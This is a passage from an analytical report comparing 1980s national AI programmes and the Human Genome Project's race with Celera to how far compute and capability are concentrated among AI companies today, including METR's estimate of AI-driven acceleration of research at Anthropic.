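Tick (1992), who worked at ICOT as a visiting researcher, acknowledges in *ICOT Evaluation Report* the criticism that it was naive to try to leapfrog commercial microprocessors whose performance grew every year. Chip makers could spread the cost of each new design over many customers, while ICOT built only a handful of machines and had to design around technology that would be old by the time the machines were finished. Private investors made the same mistake when they backed American start-ups that sold computers specialised for Lisp, the favourite language of American AI researchers. Cheaper general-purpose workstations took the start-ups' market in the late 1980s and drove them out of business, whereas MITI's project ran to the end of its plan.

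Even a great success would probably not have given Japan a long lead, because its aim of impressing the world with original research conflicted with staying ahead. ICOT published its research, welcomed foreign visitors and, from August 1992, gave away its main software. Over 2,100 people downloaded files from ICOT in little more than two years. If the methods had been valuable, American companies could have studied and built on them.

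### Strategic Computing

The American government took the Japanese challenge as seriously as it had taken Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which it spent about $1 billion over ten years. DARPA funded universities and companies to pursue a single layered plan, whereas MITI had created a central institute. The bottom layer consisted of better chips and parallel computers. The next covered general abilities such as vision, speech recognition and expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. The top layer consisted of three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

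Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of the programme, *Strategic Computing* (2002), describes a disagreement over this design. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to build up the underlying technology and let applications follow. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, wanted visible applications that would persuade Congress and the armed forces to support the programme. The resulting plan tried to advance an entire research front at once, so engineers working on an application had deadlines that depended on advances in vision or reasoning that nobody could schedule.

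The self-driving vehicle followed roads in tests, but its vision system handled changing light, shadows and rough ground poorly, and it was still far from ready for army use. DARPA cut its AI spending sharply in the late 1980s and shifted its focus to high-performance computing, where progress was easier to measure. Roland and Shiman credit the programme with significant technical successes but conclude that it never achieved machine intelligence.

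Some of the programme's results reached customers. DARPA supported several companies that built parallel computers, and the work on planning contributed to software that the American military used to organise transport during the 1991 Gulf War. These products were useful, but they did not give the United States a lead in AI comparable to its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

### MCC and Alvey

American companies also organised their own response. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium of computer and electronics firms, opened in Austin, Texas, in 1983. Its first head was Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy director of the CIA. Members paid to join and chose which shared research programmes to fund, from chip packaging and design tools to software and AI. IBM, the largest American computer company, did not join.

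The members of the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a US research consortium, competed in the same markets, so they had reason to keep their best people and ideas in-house. Over time, they also pressed MCC for results they could use soon. Its most ambitious AI project was Cyc, which began in 1984 as an attempt to write down common-sense facts and rules by hand and became a separate company in the 1990s. MCC produced patents and tools but did not give its members a lead in AI, and its board voted to dissolve it in 2000.

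Japan invited Britain to join its project, and a delegation of British officials, academics and business people went to Tokyo in October 1981. The government instead set up the Alvey Programme, named after John Alvey, the engineer who chaired the committee that proposed it. The programme ran until 1990 with a planned budget of £350 million, of which the government was to provide about £200 million and industry the rest. It covered chip-making, software engineering, knowledge-based systems and how people interact with computers.

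Alvey divided its money among about 200 projects, most of which joined several companies with universities. Researchers from Sussex and Manchester carried out the official evaluation and found that the programme had encouraged collaboration and produced good technical work but had not made British firms competitive. In 1990, Fujitsu, one of the firms that had lent researchers to ICOT, agreed to buy 80% of ICL, Britain's main computer manufacturer.

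The programmes changed how governments organised research. Treleaven writes in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that before the Japanese announcement, companies and universities in Europe had very little contact, even within one country. But it is hard for a country to gain a lead through better cooperation when every rival adopts it too. Japan's announcement of a pooled project set off several others. The Fifth Generation project had barely begun when the other governments responded, and as with the German bomb programme, they were reacting to what they feared a rival might do.

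### Committing too early

One common explanation for these failures is that a central planner has to choose an approach before anyone knows which will work, and then finds it hard to abandon that choice. The Fifth Generation project is a good example, but Cusumano describes a clearer one. In 1976, MITI brought 17 Japanese firms together to build automated tools for writing software, with a budget of ¥7.5 billion over five years. The planners chose PL/I, a programming language that never became widely accepted, and tools that processed work in batches just as programmers were switching to interactive terminals. The company teams kept to the original plan anyway, and few people outside the project had any use for the results.

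MITI's joint projects had a better record in computer hardware. In the late 1970s, Japanese firms worked together under its sponsorship to improve how they designed and made dense memory and logic chips, and Cusumano counts such projects among those that advanced the firms' skills. A likely reason is that the companies were catching up in an established industry and knew what success would look like, which the AI programmes did not.

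Early commitment can't be the whole explanation, though. Strategic Computing funded several approaches to vision, reasoning and computer design, and Alvey spread its money so widely that it hardly committed to any approach, yet neither gained a lead. In all the programmes, researchers could divide the work into projects but did not yet know which projects would add up to intelligence. Choosing one approach made this worse in Japan, because the money was not available for a sounder alternative.

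Treleaven disagrees that central planning was the weakness and considers the plan the most valuable part of the Fifth Generation project. The planners gathered the best information from around the world, agreed on a view of the future and passed it on to Japanese industry. In 1992, he still thought the plan as relevant as it had been ten years earlier. The process may well have informed companies that could not have studied the whole field alone. But a consensus can also lead everyone to make the same mistake, and this one left out the approach that eventually worked.

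### Where today's methods came from

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. It learns by adjusting the strength of the connections until its answers improve, rather than by following rules that a person has written. Modern language models are very large neural networks. In 1980, two years before ICOT opened, Kunihiko Fukushima published a layered network for recognising visual patterns, an ancestor of the systems that transformed computer vision in the 2010s. He worked at the Tokyo research laboratories of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster. Japan therefore already had an important part of the later solution when it committed its national project to logic.

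In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, the method still used to train most neural networks. It works backwards from an error in the output to calculate how much each connection contributed. The US Office of Naval Research and a private foundation supported their work. Hinton moved to Toronto the following year, where a Canadian research institute funded largely by governments helped to support him. Meanwhile, Yann LeCun developed networks for reading handwriting at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind current language models, in 2017.

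Public money therefore paid for much of the early research, and some of it even came from Strategic Computing, which supported a self-driving van at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. In the late 1980s the graduate student Dean Pomerleau trained a small neural network to steer the van. With many modest grants instead of one large plan, no single body decided which approach deserved support, so neural networks could survive long periods in which most AI researchers thought them a dead end. This system looks somewhat better in hindsight than it was, because many other small grants led nowhere and few people study those.

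It is also doubtful that a central plan built around neural networks would have succeeded in the 1980s. In 2012, Hinton and two students at Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a network trained for five to six days on two video-game graphics cards. The cards' combined peak speed was about 1,700 times that of the Cray-2, the fastest computer of 1985. Working at the same fraction of its peak, the Cray would have needed about 25 years to train the network. The million labelled images used for training did not exist in the 1980s either. The planners at ICOT were right that AI would depend on parallel processors, but those processors became cheap because of demand for better video games.

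### What the programmes left behind

Defenders of these programmes point to the people they trained. About 30 researchers from the Fifth Generation project moved to major universities between 1991 and 1993, and the New York Times credited the project with training hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers. Tick argues that this training was the project's real success. ICOT gave its researchers email, contact with rival companies and universities, and a reason to publish abroad, none of which was normal in Japanese firms at the time. Some changed employers, which surprised companies used to lifetime employment.

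These benefits were real, but they don't make a strong case for a centralised project. Tick himself suggested a permanent institute of computer science, which would train people just as well without a deadline for delivering an advanced product. He also accepted that the hardware manufacturers could presumably have learned to design processors by working on something more conventional. Training people strengthens a country but doesn't put it ahead, especially when other countries are training their own.

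Levin and Maas count Strategic Computing as a premature attempt but deny that its failure shows much about a later one. They argue that even if nine out of ten such attempts are premature, the tenth could still succeed, with consequences serious enough to prepare for. This is a sound answer to anyone who cites the 1980s as proof that a national AI project must fail. It is less reassuring for a government deciding whether to start one, because the people behind premature attempts also believed that the time was right.

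The 1980s programmes were also far too small to test what a very large one could do. Matching the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would have cost roughly $17 billion a year in the mid-1980s, about 170 times what DARPA spent on Strategic Computing. A larger budget could have paid for more chips and researchers, but not for a Cray-2 that was 1,700 times faster. A programme that began once the necessary hardware and methods existed would not face that obstacle, though private companies might already be spending heavily in the field.

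## The Human Genome Project and its private rival

The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded consortium, competed with a private company, Celera Genomics, to sequence the human genome, the complete set of human DNA. DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit, written A, C, G and T, and sequencing means working out their order. The human genome has about three billion of these units. The public project ran from 1990 to 2003. Celera entered in 1998, and both sides published drafts in February 2001. The Manhattan Project had no domestic competitor, so this case gives better evidence of how a rival affects a pooled project.

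### Sixteen centres in six countries

The US government started the project as a 15-year effort, and Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China also took part. *Challenges, Solutions, and Quality Metrics of Personal Genome Assembly* puts the cost at $3 billion. The money paid for much more than the human sequence, including new technology, maps of the chromosomes and the genomes of simpler organisms such as yeast and the fruit fly. Levin and Maas give an average of $400 million a year in 2020 dollars, about a two-hundredth of what an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost.

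Many laboratories could share the work, because machines could read only about 500 letters at a time and scientists had to break the DNA into pieces anyway. In *Stable in a Genome of Instability*, the geneticist Evan Eichler told Gitschier that until 1998 groups took responsibility for particular chromosomes and reported their results at workshops on each one.

Francis Collins, who led the American part of the project, describes the later arrangement in *Contemplating the End of the Beginning* (2001). A consortium of sixteen centres divided the genome by region. The five largest were expected to do 80–85% of the sequencing: the Whitehead Institute, Washington University, Baylor College of Medicine and the Department of Energy's Joint Genome Institute in the United States, and the Sanger Centre in Britain. The centres remained separate institutions, but a few of them did most of the work.

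### The Bermuda Principles

In February 1996, about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda to plan the sequencing. They agreed that the centres would put every assembled stretch longer than one or two thousand letters into public databases within 24 hours. *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project* adds that nobody would get first use of the data and that participants pledged not to seek patents. American policy had previously allowed laboratories six months to release their data.

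*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces daily release to biologists studying the worm *C. elegans*, who shared unfinished results to check one another's work and coordinate who did what. Two of them, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, brought the practice to the human project, where it also addressed fears that gene patents would hold back research. Another aim was to stop large centres from gaining a privileged position.

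The rule conflicted with data policies in Germany, Japan and France, which had to make exceptions to stay in the consortium. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, could insist on the rule because they paid for 90% of the human sequencing. The project was open because its main funders wanted it to be, and other funders could have pooled the same laboratories and kept the results private.

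### How Celera read the genome

The biologist Craig Venter launched Celera in May 1998 with backing from Perkin-Elmer, a manufacturer of sequencing machines. Celera planned to finish sequencing the genome within three years, while the public project was aiming for 2005. Its founders expected to spend roughly $200 million to $300 million and earn money by selling access to a database. When the public project's scientists complained that Celera would release data only every three months, Venter answered that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never", according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*.

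Celera used a method called whole-genome shotgun sequencing:

1. Technicians copied DNA from five people and broke it at random into fragments about 2,000, 10,000 or 50,000 letters long.
2. Machines read roughly 550 letters from each end of a fragment. The length of the fragment showed approximately how far apart the two reads were.
3. A computer looked for reads that overlapped and joined them into longer stretches.
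4. The computer then used the paired reads to put these stretches in order, even where there were gaps between them.
5. Scientists matched the ordered groups to known landmarks on the chromosomes.

Weitzman's *The Celera paper* describes Celera's factory-scale operation with 300 sequencing machines. The company's own paper, *The sequence of the human genome* (2001), reports 27 million reads over nine months, enough to cover the genome about five times.

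The public project first cut the genome into overlapping pieces of about 150,000 letters, worked out where each piece belonged, and then broke the pieces up for reading. In Genome Biology's *Celera defends human sequence* (2004), Waterston compared the task to reassembling shredded Sunday newspapers. Celera shredded the whole paper without first cutting it into sections. The public project's extra step took time but reduced mistakes, because human DNA contains many nearly identical repeats, and a computer that assembles the whole genome at once can more easily join the wrong copies.

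Celera's budget was far below $3 billion, but the public project had already paid for years of technical development and for the maps Celera used, and Celera stopped at a draft. Its budget therefore doesn't show that a private company could have done the whole job for a tenth of the price.

### A rival changes the timetable

The consortium revised its targets twice within a year of Celera's launch.

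| Plan | Draft sequence | Finished sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | None | 2005 |
| October 1998 | End of 2001 | 2003 |
| February 1999 | Spring 2000 | 2003 |
| What happened | June 2000 | April 2003 |

The project originally aimed for a nearly perfect sequence. The new plan was to produce a rough draft first, so that most of the genome would be in the public domain as soon as possible. An experiment in the summer of 1998 had shown that scientists could answer most of their questions with a draft.

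Collins proposed the 2000 deadline at a meeting in Houston, when the centres had sequenced less than 15% of the genome. He estimated that the five largest could soon produce up to 36 million reads a year. If each read was 500 letters long and three quarters of them succeeded, the reads would cover the genome 4.5 times, enough for a draft. But some centres would have to increase their output tenfold in a few months, and experience suggested that even tripling it in a year almost never worked.

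The centre directors accepted the deadline after a day's debate. To meet it, they had to give up some independence. Regional groups had been choosing which pieces of DNA to sequence, but the consortium began to select, track and distribute the pieces centrally. The five largest centres held weekly conference calls and submitted to monthly reviews of their output and quality. In September 1999, the consortium was well behind schedule, but by January 2000 it was sequencing 1,000 letters a second around the clock.

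On 26 June 2000, Celera and the consortium announced their results together at the White House. Celera had a first assembly, and the consortium had a rough draft. Their papers appeared the following February, Celera's in *Science* and the consortium's in *Nature*.

Collins accepts that Celera provided an added incentive, but denies that the consortium had been relaxed beforehand and says its output would have increased anyway. He had an interest in playing down a rival's influence, and many observers gave Celera the credit. But better machines were reaching both sides, and the largest American centres were about to receive much more money. The finished sequence came two years before the original target. If the project would otherwise have finished on time, Celera saved at most two years, and some of that was probably due to the machines. Celera's influence on the order of the work is clearer,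 because the consortium had not planned to publish a draft first.

### Did Celera produce its own genome?

Celera combined its reads with data the consortium published daily. The resulting dispute over scientific credit also bears on whether a private company could have sequenced the genome alone.

In March 2002, three leaders of the public project, Waterston, Lander and Sulston, argued in *On the sequencing of the human genome* that Celera had neither produced an independent sequence nor really tested its method. Celera had never published an assembly of its own reads alone. It had cut the consortium's assembled stretches into artificial reads of 550 letters, each overlapping the next by half, and fed them into its computer along with its own data. Unlike random reads, these artificial reads left no gaps, so they could preserve the consortium's work without this being obvious.

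They tested this on the finished sequence of chromosome 22. From evenly spaced reads that covered the chromosome twice, their program assembled half of the sequence into unbroken stretches of at least 421,000 letters. With random reads the figure was about 2,000 letters, and it rose to only 11,000 when the reads covered the chromosome five times. They also pointed out that Celera had used the consortium's maps to place its sequence on the chromosomes. Celera had based all its biological analysis on a second assembly, which used the consortium's data even more directly.

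Myers, Sutton and colleagues at Celera replied the following month in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*. They said they had started from 677,708 separate stretches, which the consortium's data alone could not have put in order. They also objected that chromosome 22 was an unusually easy test, because it was finished and made up only 1% of the genome. Most of the public data was rough and contained errors. When they repeated the simulation with all of it and allowed for errors, half of the sequence lay in stretches of only 6,800 letters or more. They said Celera's paired reads had provided the long-range order. Half of Celera's sequence was in ordered groups of more than 3.56 million letters, compared with 270,000 for the consortium's. But they conceded that neither of their assemblies was a completely "pure" use of the method.

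This concession did not satisfy Philip Green, a genome scientist at the University of Washington. He told Maher, in *Public Private Genome Debate Resurfaces*, that Celera's 2001 paper had explicitly claimed a whole-genome assembly and that its scientists were now backpedalling.

Better evidence came in 2004, when *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies* (Istrail, Sutton and colleagues) described a version that Celera had made in December 2001. It used Celera's reads and 104,000 pairs of short public sequences that helped with the ordering. It contained 92.7% of the letters in the nearly complete public sequence of 2003 and agreed with it on 97% of their order and orientation. Waterston was unimpressed, because Celera's version still had many gaps and the company had never turned it into a finished sequence.

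The critics were right about the 2001 paper, but about ten months later Celera's data was good enough to produce a useful draft with much less public help. So without the consortium, Celera might well have been the only organisation with most of the human genome. It would have needed other landmarks and possibly more reads, since Venter's original projection had assumed ten-fold coverage rather than five-fold.

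### What Celera's restrictions cost

In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams measured what happened to the genes that Celera sequenced first. From 2001, anyone could view Celera's draft, and academic researchers could use it freely. Companies had to pay for the data and negotiate a licence for any product based on it. These restrictions ended for each gene when the consortium sequenced it too, which everyone knew would happen by 2003.

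Williams found that Celera had held 1,682 genes in this way, about 6% of the 27,882 known. This is a good measure of Celera's lead over the public project. The lead covered a small part of the genome and lasted two years at most.

She first compared these genes with others that became available in 2001. By 2009, the Celera genes had an average of 1.2 scientific publications on their links to diseases and other traits, while the others had 2.1. About 3% of the Celera genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

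The difference might exist only because Celera's genes were less interesting, so Williams ran two more tests. She checked whether research on a gene increased once its restrictions ended, and whether genes that Celera held for longer attracted less work. Within the Celera group, signs of a gene's likely value did not predict when the consortium would sequence it, so the second comparison should be reasonably fair. She estimates that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%.

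The loss is surprisingly large, given that the restrictions were mild and about to expire. One explanation is that companies didn't think a licence was worth negotiating, and research that starts late does not fully catch up. Williams does not conclude that Celera did more harm than good. If its entry sped up the sequencing of the whole genome, the benefit could outweigh the loss on 6% of the genes. She suggests that a public body could have kept this benefit and avoided the loss by paying Celera to release its data.

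### Why nobody kept the genome to themselves

Pooling gave the consortium the largest sequencing capacity in the world, but this did not give it a lasting lead because its members had to publish their data within a day. A laboratory in a country that had contributed nothing received the same data as one in the United States. If the funders had let the centres keep their data until they finished, the consortium could have had most of the genome long before outsiders did. Whether a pooled project concentrates a capability therefore depends heavily on its publication rules. The same question arises for a consortium governed by treaty or a company deciding whether to release an open-weight AI model.

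Publication did not stop Celera from getting ahead, however, because Celera could use the consortium's data as well as its own, while the consortium had only its own. Any secretive rival has this advantage over a project that publishes. Celera's lead was small and short because the consortium kept sequencing the genes that Celera held. If the public project had stopped in 2001, its published data would have remained free, but Celera could have gone on charging for the genes that only it had sequenced.

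The consortium also worked faster because it had a rival. It raised its output, changed its priorities and centralised its planning within a year of Celera's launch. This is evidence that a pooled project can still be under pressure to hurry, but the pressure came from a company outside the pool. If a national AI project absorbed every domestic lab, that pressure would have to come from foreign rivals.

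### Where the comparison with AI fails

The genome was a fixed target. Scientists knew roughly how many letters it had and could measure how many they had read. They underestimated how long the last part would take, and *The complete sequence of a human genome* (Nurk, Koren and colleagues, 2022) filled the remaining gaps almost two decades after the project's leaders declared it finished. But the sequence did not change, so a follower could catch up by reading it. In AI, the front-runner can improve its systems while others copy the old ones, so a project could publish last year's model and keep its lead with this year's.

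The genome was also cheap to copy and use. Celera gave away its draft on a DVD, and a biologist could look up a gene on an ordinary computer. Large-scale use of an AI model takes many chips, so open release would spread AI less evenly than it spread the genome.

The most important difference is that having the genome first gave no country military power. The United States and China could belong to the same consortium and publish each day's results without losing any security. Levin and Maas similarly contrast the Human Genome Project with the Manhattan Project and Apollo, which were much more urgent geopolitically. A government that pooled its AI labs to stay ahead of a rival would have little reason to adopt anything like the Bermuda Principles.

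## Private AI companies since 2023: concentration without a plan

When Celera started, it competed with a public project that was already eight years old, but today's AI companies have no such rival. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, private firms have built most of the leading models, and no government has merged them into one project. The industry therefore shows how far competition alone concentrates AI capability. A few companies own most of the AI chips, but many more use them than own them, and no company has kept the most capable model to itself for long.

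### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents by comparing peak speeds. The estimate is rough because a chip's usefulness depends on the task and because the data doesn't cover some owners.

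Most of the leading developers are not on this list. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from cloud companies. Google and Meta own their chips, but their AI labs share them with cloud customers and the systems that choose adverts and posts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore separately estimates how much computing power five leading developers could use in December 2025. The shares in the last column assume a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation.

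| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

Together, the five had about 38% of the total. The world figure is uncertain. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. It concludes that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's supply and that the five labs together probably used less than half.

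Use of computing power may soon become much more concentrated. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's supply tripled in 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, two leading developers start with a combined 20% of the supply. At these growth rates, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. More recently, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts annual growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

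But the two companies can't outgrow the industry forever. Once they used most of the world's chips, they could keep quadrupling their computing power only if investment in chips and data centres more than doubled every year, and that investment was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Even if they did reach 80%, that share would be split between two companies.

### How long a leader stays ahead

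Epoch AI also combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

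These figures make the competition look more even than it was, because they count models rather than companies. When GPT-5.5 took first place in April 2026, it replaced another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro. On the scores Epoch AI lists, OpenAI had the top model for all but about three weeks between August 2025 and early June 2026. The time another company took to match each new OpenAI model matters more for localised capability.

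| OpenAI model (score) | Released | First rival to match it (score) | Released | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (150.0) | August 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.4) | November 2025 | 15 weeks |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (154.7) | December 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (155.6) | February 2026 | 8 weeks |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (157.9) | March 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 (158.3) | May 2026 | 12 weeks |

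So one company was usually ahead, but only by two to four months. The scores are too imprecise for exact dates (GPT-5's true score could plausibly be from 147 to 156), but errors of this size are unlikely to make a lead of years look like one of months.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind either. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. In cybersecurity the gap is six to seven months. In a review of 2025, Epoch AI found that open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

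The lead between countries is longer than the lead between companies. Competition has kept the frontier from staying with one company, but Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

### Why followers catch up

Chip owners make money by renting to whoever pays, including their competitors. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI, which builds a rival model. OpenAI rents from Amazon and Google as well as Microsoft. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* covers the documents Anthropic published before selling shares to the public. It reports that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, and that they and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with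 it.

Renting chips gives several developers access to the frontier but leaves them dependent on a few suppliers. Concentrated ownership would also make it easier to pool chips, since a government that wanted most of the world's AI chips would need to deal with only five companies.

Catching up also takes less computing power every year, because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to reach the same capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and cites one estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, and another that it falls to a tenth. In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model, V4-Pro, that scored almost the same as GPT-5 had eight and a half months earlier. Epoch AI's estimates imply that training V4-Pro took about a seventh as much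 compute as training GPT-5, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative.

A follower can also study a released model's behaviour and train on its answers. It can learn much more from open-weight models and published research. It is hard to tell how much each of these helps, because a lab that copies a rival also benefits from the general fall in costs.

Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. Meta offered top researchers enormous pay packages in 2025 to help it catch up, and others have left to start their own companies. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites an Economist count of 29 new research labs that raised a combined $23 billion in two years. OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, founded one of them, Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $8 billion. OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati,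 founded another, Thinking Machines Lab.

The funding of the new labs shows that investors will still back alternatives to the leaders, but not that these labs can keep up. At its recent rate of spending, Anthropic would spend $23 billion on compute and infrastructure in about seven months. Fewer than 35% of the new labs had released a commercial product. They could overtake a leader by finding a better method, but few could afford to copy the leader's method at the same scale. Large companies with income from other businesses, such as Meta, are the challengers most able to do that. Meta is trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

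### How many developers the market can pay for

Forethought's test of whether a second developer can cover its costs extends to any number of firms. Suppose that the market brings in revenue *R*, that *n* firms share it equally, and that each must spend a fixed amount *C* to develop a competitive model. A new firm, counted in *n*, can enter profitably as long as

*R* / *n* > *C*

If *R* is $100 billion and *C* is $15 billion, six firms receive $16.7 billion each and cover their costs. A seventh would reduce each firm's revenue to $14.3 billion, so it stays out. If the cost of a model doubles to $30 billion, only three firms can cover their costs, but if revenue doubles too, six can again. Rising training costs therefore reduce the number of firms only when costs rise faster than revenue.

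Recently, Anthropic's revenue has risen faster than its spending on compute and infrastructure. In the first half of 2025, it had $1.16 billion in revenue and spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure. In the first half of 2026, it had $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $8.95 billion. It made an operating loss of $693 million over those six months but a profit of almost $1 billion in the last three. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a much larger net loss of $80.7 billion, which came mostly from an accounting rule. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the notes that investors could exchange for its shares, and the company had to record the increase as a loss.

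Anthropic's compute bill includes the cost of running models for customers, so it isn't a direct measure of *C*. But the filing shows that a company sharing the market with several strong rivals can nearly cover its costs, which suggests the market can support more than one.

The simple calculation needs three adjustments:

- **Competition lowers prices.** If each additional firm reduces total revenue by 10%, four firms in the example receive $18.2 billion each, but a fifth would bring this down to $13.1 billion. There is room for four firms instead of six.
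- **Firms rarely get equal shares.** If the leader takes $60 billion of the $100 billion, the remaining $40 billion can support only two followers.
- **Followers can spend less.** If a firm is willing to be a year behind, its model might cost $5 billion instead of $15 billion. It can then survive on a small part of the market, though it will not be at the frontier.

Revenue seems more concentrated than capability. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, even though Chinese models are only months behind. Customers will apparently pay a lot for a small advantage, although American companies also have easier access to rich markets.

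Economists call an industry a natural monopoly when one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. AI has one of the usual features, because training a model is a large fixed cost that competing firms duplicate. This duplication matters less as more people use AI, because the cost of serving customers makes up more of the total. If training costs $10 billion and serving the whole market costs $20 billion, one firm needs $30 billion and two need $40 billion, a third more. If serving the market costs $90 billion, the second firm adds only 10%. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, so both costs are substantial.

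A market may support several firms even when one firm could serve it at the lowest cost. A new firm will enter if it expects to make a profit, which it can do by taking customers from an existing firm. Forethought argues from this that economies of scale lead to fewer projects but not necessarily to one. It adds that competition may produce enough innovation to justify the duplicated cost, and that antitrust law discourages monopolies.

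This argument is convincing as long as the products remain similar and improve at similar speeds. It assumes that a firm with a few billion dollars to spend can develop a competitive model. Forethought recognises that this might stop being true if the leading firm's AI took over the firm's research.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A company could turn a short lead into a lasting one if its AI made its research much faster and rivals had nothing comparable. The best evidence on this comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing Anthropic staff, and published its findings on 5 November 2026.

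The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on its own version of Epoch's index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's best estimate is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, it would be only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

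METR is unsure about all of this and, given other evidence, thinks the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The index relies on tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and the earlier period used for comparison may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR takes no payment for its work, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that AI companies give it access to, and free use of, their models. The report is still better evidence than the companies' own claims. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

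Figures for individual productivity are much higher. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considers this very weak evidence. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that the amount of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

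The company as a whole has sped up much less because research involves more than writing code. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instant, the researcher can work at most twice as fast. METR (2026) shows that the eightfold increase in code could have happened in two ways, and the amount of code alone doesn't show which is right. AI might have made coding at least 23 times faster, and researchers spent the time they saved on other work that was holding them back. Or AI might have made coding only somewhat faster, but the extra code was so valuable that researchers wrote much more of it.

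Faster research doesn't automatically lengthen a lead. Suppose two labs each improve by one unit a month, and one is three months behind. The leading lab then builds an AI that doubles the lab's research speed.

- If the follower builds a similar AI on reaching the same level three months later, its speed doubles too. After a year, the gap in capability has grown from three units to six, but the follower still needs only three months to close it.
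- If the follower never gets such an AI, the leader is 15 units ahead after a year, and the follower needs 15 months to reach the leader's current level.

The outcome therefore depends on whether the follower can get the same help, and so far it probably can. OpenAI, for example, is also trying to automate research and aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. Epoch AI finds that its researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has been doubling roughly every month.

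### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues examine what it would take for AI progress to go on accelerating without more people or chips. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. They describe the strength of each effect by its elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

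*ε*(new algorithms, existing algorithms) + *ε*(new algorithms, capability) × *ε*(capability, existing algorithms) > 1

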